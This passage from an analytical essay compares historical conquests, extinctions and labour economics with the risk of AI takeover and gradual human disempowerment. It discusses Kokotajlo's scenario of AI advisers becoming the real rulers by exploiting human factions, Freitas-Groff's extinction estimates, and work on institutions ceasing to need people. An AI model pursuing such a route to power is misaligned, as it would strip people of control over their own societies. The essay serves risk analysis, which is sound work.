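- Moctezuma let the survivors into his capital as curiosities and housed them near his zoo.
- The siege of 1521 was a war among local noble factions, in which leading families of the city of Texcoco formed a new alliance with Tlaxcala.

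In Restall's account, Cortés controlled very little. Cañizares-Esguerra finds most of this account convincing but objects that Restall blames only the Spaniards for the war's cruelty, when local lords also led massacres and traded captives.

If Restall is right, Mexico is a poor example of a few clever people outmanoeuvring millions. It should still worry weaker parties, because the allies who supplied almost the whole army also ended up under Spanish rule, in breach of the treaties the Spaniards had signed with them. Carballo argues that this happened because the two sides understood alliance differently. In central Mexico, a victorious city collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to expect an overlord of that kind, and they could judge the few hundred Spaniards they met much better than the kingdom behind them. But Spain was building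 an empire that ruled directly.

The alliance did bring Tlaxcala's people some success in claiming semi-autonomy as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. The essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* adds that they won exemptions from tribute and the rights to bear arms and keep their names, though its author is not a historian and relied partly on a novel and on conversations with AI systems. The Tlaxcalans defended their position by retelling their past. In the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which its compiler took to Spain to present to the king, a drawing shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys. A painted map by the neighbouring Otomi instead shows horsemen beheading people at the same first encounter.

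Other peoples might not have done as well by copying Tlaxcala. The Spaniards valued its help because they had a powerful enemy to defeat, and if every city had offered the same help, each would have had less bargaining power. The same thing happens in Mohseni's model when human groups undercut one another.

### Disease, division and failed expeditions

Epidemics make the American conquests hard to interpret. When readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers might happen only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. One reason to drop the caveat is that even if disease had killed nine in ten people in the Inca empire, the survivors would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men by thousands to one.

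An epidemic can weaken a state out of proportion to the number of people it kills. The one in Peru killed the emperor and probably his heir, which helped start the civil war that Pizarro found there. In Tenochtitlan, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months of the Spaniards' expulsion. Disease also kept killing people for generations after the fighting, while more settlers arrived from Spain, so the defeated couldn't rebuild their numbers and try again.

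The Portuguese had no such help from disease, and they gained a string of ports rather than an empire. In tropical Africa, where malaria protected the local people from outsiders, Europeans mostly stayed near the coast until the late nineteenth century. Both facts suggest that disease mattered a great deal. The best evidence for Kokotajlo's view may be the Battle of Plassey in 1757, which is not one of his three cases. Robert Clive and about 3,000 East India Company troops defeated an army of some 50,000 because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. No epidemic was involved, and within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

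In all these quick conquests, the defenders were divided. Subject cities resented the Mexica, two brothers had fought over the Inca throne, and the ruler of Bengal couldn't trust his own general. Albuquerque also used local quarrels. A small advantage was enough when the invader could add it to one side of an existing conflict.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, noting that the Mexica and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When asked, he recalls perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived.

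Less centralised societies often held out longer than empires. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their territory until the late nineteenth century. An invader who captured an emperor could give orders through him, at least for a while, but the Mapuche had no emperor to capture. Good organisation therefore helps a weaker side only if it can survive the loss of a leader.

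### Tasmania, Australia and New Zealand

Britain began to colonise Australia in 1788 and New Zealand, where a different people lived, about fifty years later. In Australia, the British treated the land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, and the Crown signed no treaties with its inhabitants. Aboriginal people mostly lived in small groups without a ruler whom the British would recognise. When the settler John Batman made his own treaty with local elders near present-day Melbourne in 1835, the governor declared it void.

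The Aboriginal people of Tasmania suffered worst. They numbered several thousand when the British arrived in 1803. The settlers wanted the open hunting grounds for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they needed almost nothing from the people already there. In the 1820s Aboriginal raiders killed about 200 colonists. In response, the government declared martial law, offered rewards for captives, and in 1830 sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts. By the mid-1830s, killing and disease had left roughly 200 people, whom the government moved to an island in Bass Strait. Their descendants and those of other Aboriginal women live in Tasmania today, but no Tasmanian language survived intact.

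The raids did real damage to the colonists, which in the bargaining models would have won the raiders better terms. But the colonists could stop the raids without making a deal, by removing the raiders.

New Zealand's Māori had more time and more to bargain with. James Cook arrived in 1769, and traders, whalers and missionaries followed well before large numbers of settlers. Māori farmed, built fortified villages called pā, and traded food and flax for muskets. They had chiefs the British could negotiate with. The timing also helped, as *Some random thoughts* notes. By 1840 the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had embarrassed the British, and a religious humanitarian movement was pressing for restraint in the colonies.

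Māori chiefs and a representative of the Crown first signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840, and more than 500 chiefs eventually signed. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and kept *tino rangatiratanga* (full chieftainship) over their lands and villages. Both texts gave Māori the rights of British subjects.

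The treaty protected Māori best while settlers depended on them. In the 1840s the colonists relied on Māori for much of their food. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, about 59,000 to 56,000, and war over land began in 1860. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori drove back an assault by a British force of about 1,700. But the Crown confiscated more than a million hectares, and Māori lost most of their remaining land through sales and a land court. By 1896 their population had fallen to about 42,000. This outcome is close to what Mohseni predicts when the stronger party stops needing the weaker one.

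The treaty was more useful to later generations. In 1975 New Zealand's parliament set up a tribunal to investigate breaches of it, and settlements since then have returned some land and money. Australia's highest court didn't recognise Aboriginal title to land until 1992.

The Māori advantages came together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Farming supported a denser population, which made forts and larger forces possible, and Māori traded surplus crops for muskets.

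### States that kept their independence

Some states that were much weaker than the powers they faced never became colonies. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan had no steam navy. But its scholars had studied European science through Dutch traders at Nagasaki for generations, and its rulers knew that Britain had recently beaten China. The rulers signed humiliating trade treaties rather than fight. After 1868 a new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the feudal domains, conscripted an army and hired foreign experts. Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

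Siam, now Thailand, was weaker than Britain and France, but it lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and both empires found it useful as a buffer. Its kings signed away control over tariffs and the right to try foreigners, rebuilt the government along European lines, and ceded territory in what are now Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia to save the core of the kingdom.

Ethiopia and the Māori chiefs both disputed the wording of a treaty with a European power, but only Ethiopia had an army large enough to settle the dispute. Its emperor, Menelik II, got rifles from several European powers, including Italy, which hoped to make him a client. The Italian text of their 1889 treaty obliged Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text merely allowed it to. When Italy tried to enforce its own reading, Menelik brought roughly 100,000 men to Adwa in 1896 and destroyed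 an Italian army of fewer than 20,000.

In the table, the size of each gap is a rough judgement.

| Weaker side | Size of the gap | Speed of contact | Leverage | Coordination | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | Large in weapons | Capital fell in about two years | Large armies, tribute | Strong capital, resentful subjects | Many communities and the language; not the state or its official religion |
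| Inca | Large in weapons | Emperor captured at first meeting | Large armies, labour | Civil war | Villages, languages, some beliefs; not the state |
| Indian Ocean ports | Small, mainly ships | Under ten years | Cannon, wealthy hinterlands | Rival rulers | Nearly everything except control of some ports and routes |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very large | About 30 years | Raids | Small separate groups | Descendants and some traditions; almost no land |
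| Aboriginal people on the mainland | Very large | Sudden locally, over a century in all | Raids, later some labour | Hundreds of separate groups | Many communities and beliefs, some languages; little land until recently |
| Māori | Large, then narrower | About 70 years from Cook to the treaty | Food, trade, muskets, forts | Tribes under chiefs | People, language, tribes, the treaty; a small part of the land |
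| Japan | Large, closed in about 50 years | Two centuries of limited contact first | Army, trade, rival powers | Central government after 1868 | People, land and independence; institutions much changed |
| Siam | Large | Centuries of earlier contact | Value as a buffer | Monarchy | Core territory, monarchy, Buddhism |
| Ethiopia | Moderate once it had rifles | About ten years from Italy's arrival on the coast to Adwa | Large army, rival suppliers | Emperor allied with regional lords | Land, monarchy and church, despite an Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941 |

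The three independent states all had time to learn what they were facing, more than one foreign power to deal with, and a government that could act for the country. These advantages did not guarantee success. Madagascar's monarchy had a European-style army and treaties with Britain and the United States, but France annexed the island in 1896, the year of the Battle of Adwa. Hawaii had a constitution and foreign recognition, but American settlers and their allies overthrew its queen in 1893.

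Japan and Ethiopia stayed independent partly by becoming more like the powers that threatened them. Japan's new leaders, mostly samurai themselves, abolished the privileges of their own class. Both countries then used their new weapons on weaker neighbours, Japan in Korea and Ethiopia, under Menelik, in the lands to its south.

### What happened to other large animals

The gap between people and other animals is wider than the gap between human societies, and animals can't close it by trading for weapons. Mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos were among the many large animals that died out after people reached their continents. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), uses an estimate that about half of the species of megafauna (very large animals) and two-thirds of the genera (groups of related species) died out in this period.

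The climate was changing too, and researchers still argue about how much of the loss it explains. Islands give clearer evidence because people reached many of them late. New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds, survived the end of the last ice age but died out within about two centuries of the arrival of the ancestors of the Māori, around 1300.

Large animals were especially vulnerable because they breed slowly, so even light hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce. Rats and pigeons, which breed quickly and live on what people leave behind, are thriving. Species that people keep for their own use are a separate case.

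All seven great ape species other than humans are now endangered or critically endangered. Hunters, loggers and farmers have caused most of the decline, and people have spread diseases to some populations, but hardly anyone wanted the apes gone. Mountain gorillas are a partial exception. Their numbers have risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000, thanks to rangers, vets and tourists who pay to see them. They live in two patches of forest surrounded by farmland, and people set the boundaries of both.

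### Turning extinctions into probabilities

In his paper, Freitas-Groff tries to put numbers on such comparisons. He uses several *reference classes*, which are sets of past cases similar enough to a new one that their frequency can serve as a first estimate. His classes for superhuman AI include newly capable species, known threats of human extinction, earlier inventions, governments and corporations, product defects, and AI systems so far.

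His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. His estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages between about 16 and 26 percent. He calls the exercise rough and expects readers to adjust the results.

The species class has the widest spread of extinction estimates, from 0 to 67 percent over fifty years. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 6.7 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives much more weight to very small estimates, is 0.5 percent.

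Much of this spread comes from counting the same evidence in several ways. Half of the megafauna species died out after humans arrived, which gives one entry of 50 percent. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven great ape species caused no extinctions, so he also enters the average across all eight, 6.25 percent. Averaging across about 450 primate species gives a third entry, 0.11 percent. He treats several other extinction figures the same way and adds data on mammals that people introduced to islands. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it.

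The choice between arithmetic and geometric means can change the result a lot. If we weight just the three megafauna entries equally, which is simpler than what Freitas-Groff does, their arithmetic mean is about 19 percent. He calculates geometric means from odds, which here are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. The cube root of their product gives odds of about 1 to 24, or 4 percent.

| Cases counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability |
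|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 50% |
| Humans and the great ape average | 28% | 21% |
| Humans, the great ape average and the primate average | 19% | 4% |

None of the rows after the first adds a new fact about extinctions. A single zero would also make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest estimate. The result therefore depends on the size of that estimate.

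He must also decide how fast an AI would move. Human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, so at a biological pace almost nothing would happen in the first fifty years. If time is measured in computation, an AI might get through the equivalent of human history in that period. He gives each assumption half the weight.

Whether to divide by eight depends on why humans were so destructive. If any large increase in intelligence counts, chimpanzees belong in the class. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. If what counts is the ability to accumulate technology and cooperate in large numbers, humans are the only member of the class, and one case can't give a frequency. Choosing a denominator therefore requires deciding whether advanced AI would be more like humans or chimpanzees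 in this respect, which is much of what the estimate was supposed to help with.

Freitas-Groff's most distinctive finding is that AI control of resources looks much more likely than human extinction. That fits the colonial cases, in which many peoples survived without their land, but his species data don't support it. In those data, the average for resource control is lower than the average for extinction, by both the arithmetic mean (6.0 percent against 6.7) and the geometric mean (0.01 percent against 0.5). The higher overall figures for resource control come from other classes, such as the share of assets that governments and companies hold, and from extrapolating how much work AI could automate. Someone who doubts that a government's share of the economy is good evidence about AI has little reason to accept the finding.

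### How far the record applies to AI

Catalogues of precedents for an AI catastrophe list conquests, coups and invasive species, each chosen because it ended badly. Such a list can show that an outcome is possible but not how common it is, because it leaves out encounters in which little happened. For example, the Portuguese traded in Japan for about a century until its rulers expelled them in 1639, and they held Macau on terms that Chinese officials set. The gap in capability was small in both cases, so they don't show that a weak party is safe from a much stronger one. The historical record may also undercount bad outcomes, since peoples who disappeared early left little trace.

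The cases are also not independent, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to three. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and two neighbouring kingdoms carried out all three conquests Kokotajlo describes, within thirty years of one another.

History may be too hopeful a guide because conquerors and conquered belonged to the same species. Japanese students could learn anything British engineers knew, so Japan could close the gap within a lifetime. If an AI's advantage lay in learning and inventing, people could buy everything it made and still fall further behind. Conquerors also grew old, caught malaria and needed people to feed them. Many wanted labourers, converts or wives, which gave them reasons to keep the conquered alive. Some felt ashamed, and the British humanitarians of the 1830s could imagine themselves in the place of the people they read about. An AI might lack that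 capacity.

The comparison between the conquest of Mexico and AI may be too bleak, because nobody in Mexico had any part in making the Spaniards. Cortés already wanted gold and rank when he arrived, and he brought smallpox without meaning to. People choose what AI systems learn from, test them before release and can retrain them. They have also been discussing intelligent machines since Samuel Butler's letter of 1863, whereas the Mexica had about two years to work out who the Spaniards were and what they wanted. *Some random thoughts* ranks understanding the other side among the more reliable things a weaker party can do, but finds it hard to say, even with five hundred years of hindsight, what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés might have delayed the conquest or brought a larger army.

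Biology matters less to how invaders gained allies than to the rest of the historical record. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look more like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them than a war between humans and robots. The side with advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would be the real rulers. They could do this without being stronger than humanity, but they would need human factions that feared each other more than they feared the advisers, as Tlaxcala feared the Mexica more than it feared 500 Spaniards.

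## What happens when the weaker party is no longer needed

Māori benefited from the settlers while the settlers depended on them for food, and Tlaxcala got good terms from the Spaniards while the Spaniards still had to defeat the Mexica. Being useful protected both peoples for a time. Cells and animals offer simpler examples of how such protection works and ends, because they don't make treaties.

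### Partners that stayed and partners that went

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside a larger cell well over a billion years ago. Few partnerships between such unequal parties have lasted as long. But as Mohseni points out, most of the mitochondria's genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control of them. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes and can't live on their own.

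*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals such as chinchillas, has no mitochondria, though its ancestors had them. A gut contains little oxygen, so those ancestors already got their energy without mitochondria, but they still needed them to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins contain. Then they picked up bacterial genes that let them make the clusters elsewhere in the cell, and eventually they lost their mitochondria.

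American horses were replaced much faster. In 1870 the United States had about 8 million horses and mules. Railways and farm machinery at first increased demand, because horses and mules hauled goods to the station and pulled the reapers, and by 1920 there were about 25 million. Then tractors, lorries and cars took over their work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they bred fewer of them, sent many to slaughter, and found other uses for the land that had grown their feed, roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. Numbers have partly recovered since, mainly because people enjoy riding.

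People still need chickens, and more than 20 billion are alive at any time. By the biological measure of number of offspring, the species has benefited greatly from people. But people decide when each bird hatches, what it eats and when it dies, and those raised for meat live about six weeks.

Mohseni concludes that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one does, or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction and keeps it on its own terms. Humans keep chickens in the second way, and people who hope to live well alongside advanced AI don't want to be kept like that.

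The obvious weakness in the comparison with horses is that people can own land, vote, go on strike and learn to operate the machines that replace them. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far these abilities would help once human work was worth very little.

### Comparative advantage in a kitchen

Economists have a standard reply to the story of the horse. A party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade if it specialises in whatever it gives up least to make. They call this *comparative advantage*. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine and one person can each either write reports or cook meals:

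| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The machine is 1,000 times better than the person at writing reports and 25 times better at cooking meals. In the time it takes each of them to cook a meal, the machine could write 10 reports and the person a quarter of one. Both sides therefore gain if the person cooks and trades each meal for more than a quarter of a report and less than 10. At 5 reports per meal, she earns 20 reports for an hour of cooking, when she could have written only one in that time. The machine's owner gives up 20 reports for the four meals, half as many as the machine could have written in the time it would have needed to cook them.

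Trade is therefore worthwhile, even with a gap this large. But the machine could cook her four meals in 0.04 hours (a little over two minutes), so nobody will pay more for an hour of her time than it costs to rent the machine for 0.04 hours. She can earn up to $20 an hour if the machine rents for $500 an hour, but only up to 20 cents if it rents for $5.

A wage of 20 cents an hour may not be as bad as it sounds. With machine time at $5 an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs 5 cents (ignoring ingredients), so an hour's wages buy four meals. If the machine gets better at cooking, her wage falls, but the price of a meal falls too. She is in trouble only if she has to pay for things that machines don't make cheaper, such as housing.

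### Scarce computing and scarce energy

Her wage depends heavily on the price of machine time. In a 2024 essay that Mohseni summarises, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better than they are at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. If every machine is busy with valuable work, nobody will want to use one for cooking, and a cook can charge more.

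Smith also gives an exception. If people can turn energy into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Suppose keeping the cook fed and housed for a day uses as much energy as running the machine for one hour. If she works ten hours, she replaces only 0.4 machine-hours, so whoever owns the energy gets more from running the machine.

A higher price for machine time doesn't help her here. If energy limits the supply of machines, machine time is expensive when energy is expensive, so her wage and her cost of living rise together and her wage always covers 40 percent of that cost. American farmers faced a similar choice when they could use the same field to grow either horse feed or something else. Smith's argument is therefore most reliable while the bottleneck is chips, or something else that people don't need for survival.

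People might also keep jobs that machines can't do by definition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes that people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage over AI. If diners want a human waiter, a machine is no substitute at any price, so the cost of a machine no longer limits the waiter's wage. But if the diners have lost their own jobs, demand for waiters depends on whoever still has an income, and a few very rich people wouldn't eat out often enough to employ many waiters.

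### Why wages might rise before they fall

Even if full automation would push wages down, they may rise at first. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified curve based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero by a fixed date. Wages climb at first, then collapse before the last task is automated.

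An invented economy of 100 workers and 900 machines shows the same pattern. One unit of output takes an hour of labour in total, divided among many tasks, all essential. Machines work at the same speed as people but can do only the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per hour | Machines in use | Hourly pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 2 |
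| 80% | 500 | 400 | 5 |
| 89% | 909 | 809 | 9.1 |
| 91% | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |

Until 90 percent of the tasks are automated, there are spare machines but no spare workers. Machine owners compete for workers, who end up with all the income. At 91 percent, the tasks that only people can do keep just 90 of the 100 workers busy. The other ten have to do work a machine could do, so employers will pay them no more than they would pay for a machine. Since any worker could replace any other, everyone's pay falls to that level. The drop would be more gradual in a real economy, where people differ and businesses can partly replace one task with another.

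Mohseni says that Korinek and Suh (2024) and the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reach the same end point, in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. In the example, workers finish with the same pay they had before automation, but their share of income has fallen from 100 percent to 10 percent, and it would fall to 1 percent with 9,900 machines. If machine owners then want the workers' land for something else, they can easily outbid the workers.

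The example also suggests that pay is a poor warning sign. Workers are best off at 89 percent, just before the collapse. The number of American horses likewise peaked after tractors went on sale.

Cheap AI may also raise unemployment less than expensive AI, at least early on. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person. The rise was larger at equal cost because firms that saved nothing by using AI had less reason to expand. All of that rise came from reduced hiring. At the lower cost, dismissals accounted for more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did, though most of the people dismissed found work again.

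These results come from a simulation and depend heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. They also describe an economy in which a growing firm still has some use for people, whereas under full automation it could expand by adding only machines.

American workers' share of income is already falling. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of the country's output as remarkably stable, at around 60 percent for over a century, but Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, reports a record low this year. It also reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic. Much of that period came before AI could do many people's jobs, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

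### Why institutions serve people

As Mohseni notes, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers who remain indispensable keep bargaining power in politics as well as in labour markets. Kulveit and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system planning to take it.

They argue that people keep these systems in line in two ways. One is deliberate, through votes, boycotts and strikes. The other comes from institutions' need for people, which is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

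A government that relies on income tax has a reason to want productive citizens, and one that needs soldiers has to keep their families on its side. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems generate the revenue and do the policing, governments lose less by ignoring people.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could sustain such an ideology without healthy human followers.

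People could stop being needed even if nobody wants that. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Students may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, and employers may stop teaching them, which would leave people less able to compete with AI.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. The tax rate could be low. If wages make up 60 percent of the economy, and AI makes the economy ten times larger while wages fall to zero, a 6 percent tax on the new economy would replace all the lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would come to depend on the state for income just as the state stops depending on them for taxes. Today a government risks losing revenue if it treats taxpayers badly. A government funded by AI profits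 would not face that risk, and it could threaten to stop paying people.

People might still live well under such a government. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but decide less and less of what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. People lose their say in both cases, so both are displacement as defined earlier.

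History only partly supports the theory, because people have often been needed without having any influence. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. To have influence, workers must also be able to withhold their labour, which is hard if they face violence for stopping. So a fall in demand for human work would remove one source of influence, but the loss would matter most in countries where people can already withhold their labour.

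### States that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI's effect on governments to the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from resources such as oil a *rentier state*. Its government has less reason to invest in its people, and AI could put every government in that position. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics, and that oil money lets rulers buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

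The evidence broadly fits. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which supports the view that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes. But it is hard to tell how much of this is due to oil. The Gulf's ruling families were in power before they exported any, so oil may have preserved their rule rather than created it.

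Norway, the best-known exception, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Its governments put the oil revenue into a national fund and aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway also taxes its people heavily and depends on their work, so it never became the kind of state Drago and Laine worry about.

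Some oil-rich autocracies have treated their people much better than others. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens free healthcare and well-paid government jobs and charge them no income tax, though citizens have little control over who rules them. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family became extremely rich while most people stayed poor. So a ruler who doesn't need the population can still choose to be generous, perhaps out of loyalty, religion or fear of revolt.

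The comparison with oil states may be too optimistic about AI because it assumes that governments will still fear revolt. Even the richest oil state needs human guards, who can change sides. A government with loyal automated forces wouldn't face that risk.

### Workers who can be undercut

Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work. Neither country could function without them, yet they have fewer rights than citizens whose work the state could do without. One reason is that employers can replace any one worker with another from abroad.

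This is why competing human groups undercut one another in Mohseni's model. Suppose an AI company would pay up to 100 for one team of technicians, and two towns each have a team that would be worth 20 to the town at home. If one town asks for 60, the other can ask for 50, and so on until the price falls to about 20, even though the technicians are still worth 100 to the company. If the towns bargained together, they could ask for much more.

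Mohseni calls this the bargaining counterpart of Restrepo's result on wages. A machine that can do the job is like another town offering technicians, except that the machine's price may keep falling.

Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) argue that the foundations of union power have eroded so far across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that organised labour can now do little to defend democracy. Unions rely heavily on institutional support they won when they were stronger. A government dismantling democracy could withdraw that support, so unions have a reason to accommodate such a government. This is especially true of public sector workers, who make up nearly half of union members in the United States. Protections can therefore outlast the bargaining power that produced them, but workers may not be able to rely on them when they need them most.

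A group that controlled the supply of advanced chips couldn't be undercut as the two towns were, but Mohseni notes that everyone else would depend on how that group chose to treat them.

### If people own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, bases its economic objection mainly on the fact that many people own shares, unlike the horses that tractors replaced. It accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly make more AI systems until competition drives their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

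On this view, a small group of people would probably end up with enormous power. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control and, if their AI systems were honest, would get plenty of warning that they were losing it. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

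The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that ownership would protect people for long. He questions whether property rights would survive indefinitely, and argues that if AI systems could own capital, they would earn the best returns and end up controlling all of it. People who live on investments are also more exposed to confiscation than people who work, because a nurse whose savings are stolen still gets paid next month, while a shareholder whose shares are confiscated has no other income.

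The two sides disagree less about what happens to most people than it may seem. Both expect that people who own little could lose most of their influence, and they differ mainly over whether a small elite would keep its influence. If the critic is right, everyone else's future depends on that elite, which is better than extinction but still leaves most of humanity displaced.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. An AI system that was more competent than people and shared their goals might give them more control over what happens, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a court case. This is a fair objection to measuring disempowerment by how much work AI does. But a client can dismiss her lawyer, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when people can no longer dismiss the AI.

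People may have time to respond, since the problem would develop gradually and they could learn as it did. But the wage example shows that conditions can keep improving until shortly before they get much worse. People also lose some of their power to demand changes each time an institution becomes able to run without them.

The critic's attempt to strengthen the theory is more persuasive than the version the critic attacks. The critic imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their systems for particular customers. The systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people either. People who hand over more control to them get ahead, and adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the idea that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. People who object use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The critic found this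 scenario more convincing than expected.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises theories of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He compares people's likely reaction to a bank run, in which customers can bring down a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off political conflict long before the technology could replace everyone.

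The simplest versions of the theory do leave out resistance, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and expect AI surveillance to make it less effective. Timing also matters, because a strike by lorry drivers can stop a country today but would achieve nothing once the lorries drove themselves. Jedlička's argument makes the outcome harder to predict and gives people who want to resist a reason to start early.

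### What researchers have measured so far

Adoption figures are a poor test of the theory. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense. A programmer might use it to build things she could never have built alone, or she might approve whatever code it writes because she no longer understands the code. Both would appear as heavy use. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with users.

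Striking examples raise the same problem. The *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, in which one of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs, includes Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use online public services. Its new title sounds alarming, but the title matters less than whether officials can overrule the system and whether they ever do.

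The largest relevant study from 2026, *Who's in Charge?*, looked at individual conversations rather than institutions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users might form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed the potential for severe harm, though rates were considerably higher on personal subjects such as relationships.

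The low rate is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' theory, which could be true even if every conversation were harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible connection between the two. If teams of people and AI systems worked more efficiently than people alone, but their work departed from human values, they could win business from all-human teams, and more of the economy would move away from human values. The study didn't test whether this is happening.

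Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend more direct measures that track how much of each "decisive coalition", roughly the group whose agreement settles a matter, is still human. This would need some care, because if three members of a five-person lending committee always follow the software's advice, the software decides every loan even though the whole committee is human.

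They also recommend checking whether an organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to. A hospital may keep the legal right to replace its diagnostic software with doctors, but if it stopped training radiologists ten years ago, it has nobody to replace the software with.

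## How weaker societies came to hold different values

A people may survive contact with a stronger one, but its children may grow up with different values. Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, wrote a blog post, *Aliens*, about first contact with another civilisation. He imagines visitors so morally advanced that they would never exterminate us, but who might still find some human customs repugnant and stop them. Turchin calls the replacement of one culture by another "ethnocide". His example is the Native Americans who survived European germs and wars, most of whom ended up with the Europeans' religion and languages.

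Force is the most obvious way to change what a surviving people wants, but rewards, imitation and the collapse of an old way of life can do so too, sometimes unintentionally.

### Taking the children away

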